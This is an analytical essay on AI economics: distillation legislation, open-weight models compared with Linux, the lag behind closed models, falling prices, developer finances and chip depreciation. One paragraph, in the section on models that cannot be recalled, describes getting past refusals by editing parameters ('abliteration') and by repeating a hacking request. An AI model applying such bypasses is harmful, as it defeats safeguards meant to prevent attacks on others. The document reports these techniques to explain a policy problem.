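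The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the programme would cost $35 million to run through 2031, and expected it to affect very few people and entities (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). H.R. 8283 was not among them. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

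MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a later bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with the industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them.

In November, Hansen was still calling for Entity List sanctions against the accused laboratories, and there is no public sign that the government has imposed any for distillation. The Commerce Department did add Megaspeed and six affiliates to the list that month, but out of concern that chips were being diverted to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

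The clone analogy partly holds. Distillation probably helps followers offer some of a leader's most valuable skills at a lower price, and neither copyright nor contract law looks strong enough to prevent it. But IBM's rivals had to copy the BIOS only once and could buy every other part of the computer. An AI developer that relies on distillation still has to build most of its model, and for the next generation it again needs a developer that allows its model to be distilled or doesn't notice.

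## Open-weight models and open-source software

A company that builds on an open-weight model doesn't have to distil anything in secret, because the developer has already given the parameters away. Some forecasters expect such models to become the foundation of the AI industry, as free software became the foundation of web servers and most phones:

1. Linux and Android spread because their core software was free, and companies that sold complements paid to develop it.
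2. Companies with complements to sell also release open-weight models.
3. So open models will become the common base on which other companies build.

### What "open" allows

Programmers write software as source code, which another program translates into a form a computer can run. An open-source licence lets anyone read the source code, change it, rebuild the program and pass on the result. An open standard is a published specification, such as the Model Context Protocol, that closed products can also follow.

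Users can change an open-weight model through further training. But its parameters don't reveal what data the developer used or how, so nobody else can rebuild the model from them.

| | Inspect | Change | Rebuild | Redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source program | Source code | Yes | Yes, usually on an ordinary computer | Yes |
| Model with published data and training code | Parameters, data and code | Yes | Yes, for the price of a training run | If the licence allows it |
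| Open-weight model | Parameters only | Yes, by further training | No | If the licence allows it |
| Open standard | Specification | Usually through the body that maintains it | Anyone can write software that follows it | Usually |

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks AI developers to describe their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none met this requirement. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that did release its model's weights, data and training code.

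Other writers use looser definitions. In *Open and Closed* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk calls a model "fully open" if it has an approved open-source licence. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 meets that definition because it has the permissive MIT licence, although *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its training data and methods as undisclosed.

### Who paid for Linux and Android

Linus Torvalds began Linux as a student in 1991, and volunteers did much of the early work. Companies later paid many of the programmers. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year to help it sell servers and consulting. Intel wanted to sell processors, and Red Hat sold technical support. Google bought Android in 2005 and gave phone makers the core system because it earned money from advertising and apps when people used their phones.

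A free product still needs the right complements. Linux came to run most servers but won only a small share of desktop computers, where people wanted programs that ran on Windows. RedMonk notes that closed software led and open software followed in operating systems, virtualisation and mobile, while open software led in programming languages and web servers. It puts AI models in the group where closed software led.

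### Small contributions and large training runs

Suppose a hospital's network card keeps disconnecting under Linux. An engineer there writes 20 lines of code to fix it and sends them to the maintainers, who check the change and include it in the next release. Everyone with the same card benefits, and the hospital doesn't have to maintain its own version of Linux. Thousands of such changes improve Linux, and no contributor has to develop all of it.

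Changes to an open-weight model are harder to combine than changes to open-source software. If a hospital fine-tunes an open model to read X-ray reports and a law firm fine-tunes the same model to read contracts, each ends up with its own altered parameters. Merging them sometimes works, but it can make the model worse at both jobs, and no maintainer can review the changes line by line. A much better general model usually takes a large training run, which one organisation has to fund.

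KrASIA reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 percent for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai used the same base model for both and attributed the new cyber capabilities to more reinforcement learning. Another company could have tried the same with GLM-5.2's public weights, but it would have needed its own chips, training problems and staff.

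Running a model costs money too. Linux runs on a computer the user already has, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Just holding them in memory requires 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each, so most customers pay a company to host the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that competition between hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing.

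That cost can still be substantial. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models carry out simulated attacks on computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at advertised prices, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How far behind open models are

An open-weight model is less useful as a common base if it is far behind closed models. The usual measure is open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and the first open-weight model reaching it. On its general index, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months for January to May 2026.

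The extra month may not reflect a real change. The 90 percent interval for the earlier estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch AI calculated the later estimate differently. The lag also varied considerably within the first period. Until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 matched the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The definition of catching up makes a larger difference. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months instead of four. The six-month figure fits better with Epoch AI's finding that open models were on average 8 points behind in 2026, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

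The lag also depends on the skill. In cyber capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model four months older on short tasks, but like one nearly seven months older in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

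A single benchmark can give a very different estimate of how far one model lags behind others. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws.

In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, measured from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. Private benchmarks keep their questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to them. The larger lag on private benchmarks may be partly an artefact of testing. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose copies sometimes perform worse than the developer's. Epoch AI nevertheless cites open models' weaker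 results on private benchmarks as a reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis think open models are catching up with closed ones faster than before. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open models took to match an early closed model from each era.

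| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17-month period starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but they have only three eras of data, and the last halving depends on choosing Opus 4.5 over GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their own tests.

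The reasoning figure is also open to dispute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, on which the original R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. o1-preview was released 130 days before R1. If open models caught up with o1-preview in those 4.3 months, they did not catch up any faster in the agentic era.

The capability gap between open and closed models can grow even if the time lag between them stays constant. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, compared with the frontier's recent 14. If open models always trail by six months, they are 3 points behind at the slower pace and 7 points behind at the faster one. Five points roughly double the length of task a model can complete, so the leading closed model can handle tasks 1.5 times as long as the best open model can when it is 3 points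 ahead, and 2.6 times as long when it is 7 points ahead.

GLM-5.2 gave a similar impression in June 2026. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

Customers may not care about the gap if an open model is good enough for their work. According to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, from the Japanese technology site @IT, RedMonk thinks open models became good enough between April and July 2026, judged against the closed models of November 2025. But Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their own set of benchmarks.

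### Who pays for open models

Several companies release open models for reasons much like those that lead companies to support Linux. Nvidia's Nemotron models encourage people to buy its chips, and IBM's Granite models help it sell consulting and software. Alibaba and Google use open models to attract customers to their clouds. Nvidia, Dell, IBM and Microsoft were among the companies that signed a July 2026 letter against restricting open models, according to @IT. OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not.

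Complements explain less about Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open model in early December 2026 by Raschka's measure. Moonshot mainly sells access to its own models, so when it publishes the weights, other hosts can sell the same model without having paid to train it. @IT reports that China supports Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, because it sees open models as a way to lead the world in AI. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, fits the Linux pattern better because Amazon rents out computers to run it, but Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

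These companies can stop giving models away when their interests change. Meta released its Llama models openly for years but kept Muse Spark closed at its launch in April 2026. By October it had released Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* describes that release as an attempt to regain lost ground. OpenAI switched from open to closed models with GPT-3 and later released gpt-oss openly.

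Others have kept publishing weights but on stricter terms. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model while offering a much smaller one under a permissive licence. @IT also reports that developers generally wait longer than before between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have shifted from safety reviews toward commercial concerns. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, waited 96 days with Llama 3.1, and never released the weights of its larger Behemoth model.

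If these companies stopped releasing open models, people could keep using the ones they had downloaded, but the lag would grow by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open model had replaced it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If the gap in points grew by 14 a year, a gap of 8 would reach 22 after one year. Another company could extend the life of the last open model with more training, as Z.ai did with its own base model, but somebody would eventually have to pay for a new one.

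Linux users are better protected than users of open-weight models when a major contributor leaves. If IBM stopped contributing to Linux, the other companies would still have all the source code and could divide up the work. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open-model releases are voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them. It proposes letting leading model developers cooperate on security without antitrust liability if they commit to publishing capable open models on a predictable schedule.

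### Models that nobody can recall

In December 2021, the maintainers of Log4j, a free tool used in a vast number of programs, had to fix a serious security flaw and published a new version within days. They couldn't recall the old copies, but companies hurried to replace them because the flaw exposed their own systems.

Someone who uses an open-weight model to attack other people has no such reason to install a safer version. The developer can train one, but the old copies stay in use. The developer of a closed model can ban the attacker's account, add a filter or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently.

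Safeguards trained into the model don't solve this problem. A user who has the parameters can find the internal activity that distinguishes refused requests from accepted ones and edit the parameters to suppress it. This is one form of what CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* calls "model abliteration". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got around the refusals without editing the parameters, by repeating the request a few times.

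Permanence benefits ordinary users because a supplier can't change or retire a model they have downloaded. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple, with "no rollbacks".

However, because developers can't undo a release, they have a reason to hold back their most capable models. Axios reported in August that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, although Epoch AI was counting it as an open-weight model by October. Linux developers had little reason to withhold an improvement on safety grounds.

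The analogy with Linux and Android supports the prediction that open models will be a common base for work that doesn't need the latest capabilities. Sellers of chips and cloud computing have a lasting reason to fund models for that work. The analogy gives much less reason to expect open models to stay within a few months of the frontier, because that depends on a few companies and the Chinese government continuing to pay for expensive training runs and give away the results.

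## Falling prices

Some forecasters expect competition to push the price of closed models toward the cost of computing, as it does with open ones. They argue from two products whose prices collapsed:

1. Bandwidth and memory chips became much cheaper year after year.
2. Both turned into commodities, which customers buy from whoever charges least, and much of the profit went to other companies.
3. AI is getting cheaper even faster.
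4. So AI models will become commodities, and the profit will go to another layer of the stack.

In a March 2026 paper quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), Jared James Grogan predicted that inference costs would "approach zero" and wrote that training large models is "not a durable competitive moat", meaning that it gives no lasting protection from rivals.

### Four kinds of price

People who say AI is getting cheaper may mean any of four things. The list price is what a developer charges for a million tokens from a particular model. The price of a fixed capability is the least a customer can pay, from any seller, for a model that reaches a given standard, such as GPT-4's score on a science test. The price of a completed task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task uses. A customer's total spending is the price per task multiplied by the number of tasks.

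These can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company replaces an old model with a newer one that reasons at length before it answers:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $0.20 | 50 times lower |
| Tokens per task | 50,000 | 1 million | 20 times higher |
| Price per task | $0.50 | $0.20 | 2.5 times lower |
| Tasks per month | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 times higher |
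| Monthly spending | $500 | $1,000 | 2 times higher |

The company's token price fell by 98 percent, and its bill doubled.

Even the list price varies by type of token. Developers charge more for output than for input, and much less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. An agent that writes code sends most of its earlier work back to the model at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that when Kimi K3 reasoned briefly in tests, cached input made up about 90 percent of the tokens but 27 percent of the cost, while output made up under 4 percent of the tokens and more than half the cost.

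### Estimates of the decline

Epoch AI estimated the steepest decline, using the price of a fixed level of capability. For a given benchmark score, it found the cheapest model at each date that scored at least as high, then fitted an exponential trend to the prices. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model did better on a test of PhD-level science questions and cost $0.12 per million tokens. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell by a median of 50-fold per year, with individual trends between 9-fold and 900-fold. The median was 200-fold for prices from January 2024 onward.

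Together, these trends are based on 36 distinct prices, the latest from February 2025. They exclude reasoning models, whose long outputs would make a price per token misleading.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included reasoning models by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. If the best available score cost $100 one year, the same score would cost $10 to $20 the next, and the new best score would cost $300 or more.

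Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In September 2026, Epoch AI used that rate to claim that AI was getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much slower declines between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu tracked the posted price of each model from month to month, as statistical agencies often do, and found a fall of only 7 percent a year. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. To capture that improvement, Zhu estimated how price varies with capability and found that the price of equal capability fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

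In Zhu's central estimate, that entire fall occurred in 2025. The index rose slightly from January to July 2026, though the interval is wide enough to include a fall. The annual rate therefore depends on the months chosen, and drops to 35 percent if the series starts one month later. Zhu's data don't establish a decline for completed tasks. But they are too limited to refute Emberson and Roodman, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models in that study's cost frontier and because Zhu had to apply token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months.

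These results differ partly because Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that met a standard, while Zhu averaged across everything on sale. Prices also seem to fall fastest when a capability is new. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, models with the highest science scores became 31 times cheaper a year, and those with the lowest only 1.7 times cheaper. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no steady trend.

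### Computing, telephone calls and bandwidth

The economist William Nordhaus traced the cost of a standard computation back to the nineteenth century and found that it fell by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year for six decades after the Second World War. A three-minute call from New York to London cost about $245 in 1930 and $3.30 in 1990, both in 1990 dollars. Internet transit, the bandwidth that networks buy to reach the rest of the internet, cost about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 and $5 in 2010.

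| Price | Period | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic call | 1930 to 1990 | 1.07 |
| Standard computation | 1940s to 2006 | About 1.5 |
| Internet transit | 1998 to 2010 | 1.6 |
| AI, average list price at equal capability (Zhu) | 2025 to mid-2026 | 1.7 |
| AI, running a benchmark at a given score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024 to 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| AI, completing a task (Emberson and Roodman) | Since 2023 | 13 |
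| AI, cheapest model at a given score (Epoch AI) | 2023 to early 2025 | 50 |

By the measure Gundlach and colleagues used, AI prices fell as much in one year as bandwidth prices did in three and a half to five. By Zhu's measure, the rate of decline is barely outside the historical range. Each AI figure covers only two or three years, while the others cover at least twelve, and a short period may happen to be exceptional. Transit prices also halved in some single years. AI is probably getting cheaper faster than these earlier products did, but the claim that it is doing so 30 times as fast depends on choosing the most favourable measure.

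### Why cheap products became commodities

A product can get cheaper without becoming a commodity. Intel's processors delivered far more computing per dollar every few years, but Intel earned high margins for decades because few other companies could make compatible chips. Zhu notes that the improvement came from new chips, while the posted prices of older ones hardly moved, and that AI models show the same pattern.

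The commodity prediction depends on buyers treating suppliers as interchangeable. A megabit carries the same traffic whichever carrier sells it. Memory makers built chips to common standards, so a computer manufacturer could replace one company's chips with another's. When capacity exceeded demand, suppliers had little to compete on except price.

Carriers also had far more fibre than traffic after the telecom boom, whereas AI developers seem to have had too little capacity to meet demand. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an informal estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them only three- to fourfold. Such a shortage would let suppliers charge more even for a fairly standard product, so downward pressure on prices could increase once capacity catches up.

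### Do buyers treat models as interchangeable?

Ramp's American business customers paid their suppliers an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 by September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. Some of the fall came from price cuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 percent, and that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. The rest came from customers choosing cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September.

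But customers still paid Anthropic an average of $0.90 per million tokens and OpenAI $0.48. Customers don't pay nearly double for interchangeable bandwidth. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, concluded that Anthropic probably had some pricing power, though it was "wearing down" as OpenAI won usage with lower prices. The gap is imperfect evidence because the averages cover all of each company's models. Anthropic's customers may have bought more of its expensive models, and some models may do more work per token than others.

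Open models, which should be the closest thing to a commodity, had won little of this market. Roytburg reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp used open-source or Chinese models. Investors in Chinese developers seem more worried that customers will replace one model with another. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in a rival of Moonshot with $106 million in annual revenue fell 40 percent in the two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3.

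### Paying for the newest model

Older models can become almost free without reducing demand for the newest one. Suppose a software company has 100 bugs, and an engineer charges $300 to fix each one. An old model costs $0.10 per attempt and fixes 40. The newest costs $10 per attempt and fixes those 40 and another 30. If the company tries the old model once on each bug, it spends $10 on the model and $18,000 on the engineer, who fixes the remaining 60. With the newest model, it spends $1,000 on the model and $9,000 on the engineer. The newest model is worth buying at 100 times the price, and it still would be if the old one were free, because that would save the company only $10.

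The cheapest approach is to try the old model first and send its 60 failures to the new one, which brings the total to $9,610. The company then spends $600 on the frontier model instead of $1,000. Frontier models can lose usage this way even though customers still need them for the hardest work.

The frontier developer's main problem would be a rival that fixes the same 70 bugs for $2 each, because customers would have no reason to pay $10, however valuable the repairs are. Kharazian makes a similar point about Ramp's customers. Average prices rose when Anthropic and OpenAI launched new flagship models, then fell back, because businesses compare prices with the alternatives and the mid-tier models "are also really good".

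AI is priced well below the value of its work. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as human labour on tasks they complete half the time. The cost per task has risen, which Redwood attributes to models taking on longer tasks. But a developer could charge up to the cost of human labour only if it had no competitors.

### Revenue and margins in 2026

If models were already commodities, developers' prices should be close to the cost of running them. The latest accounts don't show that clearly.

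| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth from second quarter | About 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

OpenAI's figures come from press reports of an investor presentation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites an unnamed source for the presentation. Anthropic's revenue and loss come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1*. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited. The adjusted margins leave out some expenses, so Anthropic can have a positive margin and an operating loss in the same quarter.

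The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. This difference contributed to a September estimate of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue. The actual figure was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

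OpenAI's accounts for 2025 separate the cost of serving customers from research. According to documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and Jacobs describes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, revenue was $13.07 billion and the direct cost of providing the service was $7.5 billion, for a gross margin of 43 percent, up from 28 percent in 2024. Customers as a group therefore paid well above direct cost, although companies have some freedom in deciding which computing bills count as research. The company lost money mainly because it spent another $19.18 billion on research and development.

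Anthropic's customers also spent much more as tokens got cheaper. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. They may have switched work from other suppliers or found new uses for Claude.

### Revenue and lasting profit

Revenue growth is weak evidence of lasting profit. Memory-chip makers' sales grew for decades, while their profits rose and fell with the price of memory. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, and finds that such spending is growing fourfold a year. Anthropic has also committed to future purchases and leases, almost all for computing,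 worth $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

The company warned investors that its growth could slow. Some of those investors had just cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

OpenAI's autumn shows how quickly growth can stop. *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary from Freedom Bunker, cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal forecast. The sources blamed a cool reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI's share of combined business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models on OpenRouter had risen from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after GPT-6 came out, then fallen back to the mid-30s. The shift toward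 GPT-6 suggests that buyers saw a difference between models, but they moved away within weeks, so a better model may earn a premium only briefly.

Some of the money already goes to other layers of the stack. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, equal to 81 percent of OpenAI's revenue that year. Microsoft had to cover its own costs from that money.

The commodity prediction holds for capabilities that several developers already offer, because buyers can choose among them on price and old capability has become very cheap. The newest models are an exception as long as they do valuable work that cheaper ones can't. Their developers could still fail to make a lasting profit, but the more likely cause would be the cost of replacing each model before it loses its price premium.

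## What an investment bust leaves behind

AI companies may never earn back what they are spending on computing. Their investors would then lose money, but the data centres would still be standing, and earlier busts suggest that other people could make good use of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Investors in railways, electricity and fibre-optic cable lost heavily when their booms ended.
2. The public went on using what they had built for decades, often cheaply.
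3. AI companies are also building expensive infrastructure.
4. So an AI crash would leave useful infrastructure behind.

In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, accepts that past busts left useful infrastructure behind but doubts that an AI bust would do the same. He thinks the earlier infrastructure benefited people other than its owners because it lasted for decades and the owners could take only a small part of what their customers gained from it. He argues that AI chips lose their economic value within one to three years, and that AI suppliers are much better placed than railways were to take their customers' gains.

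### Railways, electricity and fibre

Liaquat Ahamed (2026), who wrote a book on the crash of 1873, thinks the railway boom may be the most instructive parallel to AI. After the crash, according to Kshirsagar, the industry consolidated until seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track. The trains kept running, and track laid in the 1880s was still worth using in the 1920s.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) uses census records to measure how much manufacturing grew in counties that gained cheaper access to distant markets. It estimates that without railways, American productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower with the same population, and 27 percent lower if the population had also been smaller as a result. It also estimates that every $100 of railway capital produced $48 of benefit to society a year, of which the railways kept only 7 percent,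 or about $3.40. Mortgage rates averaged about 8 percent, so a railway could greatly benefit its region and still be a bad investment. Landowners gained too. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck) estimates that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64 percent. Both papers' estimates cover the whole network, including lines that never failed.

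Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, but power stations of that period lasted forty to fifty years. Electricity had already changed manufacturing by then. Paul David (1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Owners didn't want to scrap serviceable factories designed for steam or water power. Once they put a separate motor on each machine, they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

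David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. They attribute the surge partly to changes in the labour market after mass immigration ended. The surge also came before Insull's collapse, so it is evidence of how cheap power helped customers during a boom, not of how they benefited from the crash.

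Fibre fits the hopeful argument better, because carriers had so much to spare. Long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, according to Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the telecom bubble. Deseret News reported in June 2001 that the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million.

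The cable itself may have mattered less than people suppose. In NANOG's *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko had the impression that carriers never used much of the fibre from around 2000 because better fibre became available. Carriers had often buried four ducts and filled only one, and some later ran new fibre through the empty ones. Another engineer thought most of the old long-distance cable should still work. Odlyzko asked for hard data, but nobody supplied any.

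Lighting old fibre also took more money. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reported that the carrier Qwest said this cost one to two times as much as laying the fibre. Empty pipe may have been the most useful thing the telecom boom left behind.

### How long a chip lasts

A chip can stop being useful because it breaks or because a better one makes it too expensive to run. Debates about AI chips often confuse these two causes with each other and with the lifespan that the owner's accountants assume, which affects neither.

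The evidence that chips break early is weak. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* relies partly on an unnamed Google architect, who said that heavily used AI chips last one or two years, and three at most. Nvidia's finance chief said in November 2025 that chips shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization", according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and we can't tell from the surviving chips how many failed. But *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that people still buy Nvidia's V100, which is nearly ten years old. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that some customers have renewed contracts through 2028 for the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Suppliers would be unlikely to agree to that if they expected the chips to fail in their third year.

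Accountants spread a chip's cost over its expected life, which is called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life therefore raises reported profit without any change in the underlying business. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) explains that the large cloud companies used to assume their servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which added $2.6 billion to its 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

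The investor Michael Burry estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because companies may plan to keep the same chip for different lengths of time, and one that assumes too long a life will eventually have to report the loss. Amazon, for example, took about $920 million in charges on equipment it retired early. But Burry's suspicion has a precedent in Bitcoin miners, who wrote off their machines over five years when the machines' estimated economic life was 16 months, according to DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025).

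Depreciation schedules could affect when a bust comes, because investors may be relying on overstated profits. The schedules have little effect on what the bust leaves behind, since a fully depreciated chip can still process requests for someone else.

### Rents for older chips

Kshirsagar has a better argument about obsolescence. A data centre can draw only so much power, so an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could turn into more work. His *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025) reports that H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10, which he thought was barely above operating cost. He predicted that once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became plentiful, H100s in data centres short of power would be "untenable at any rental price".

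Rents for most of these chips have risen since then. SemiAnalysis surveys one-year contracts. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports rents from Silicon Data, the source Kshirsagar used. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) takes the median of posted prices.

| Rent per chip per hour | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| H100, Silicon Data | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Close to $3 (August 2026) |
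| Chips from 2020 to 2023, posted price | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) |
| Older chips, posted price | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) |

Two October reports on another dataset disagree about how much H100 rents rose during 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35 percent, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 54 percent. Both say that rents also rose for the A100, which is six years old. A chip's economic life therefore looks longer than one to three years. Median posted rents for older chips did fall 40 percent in two years, although the listings used to calculate them change from month to month.

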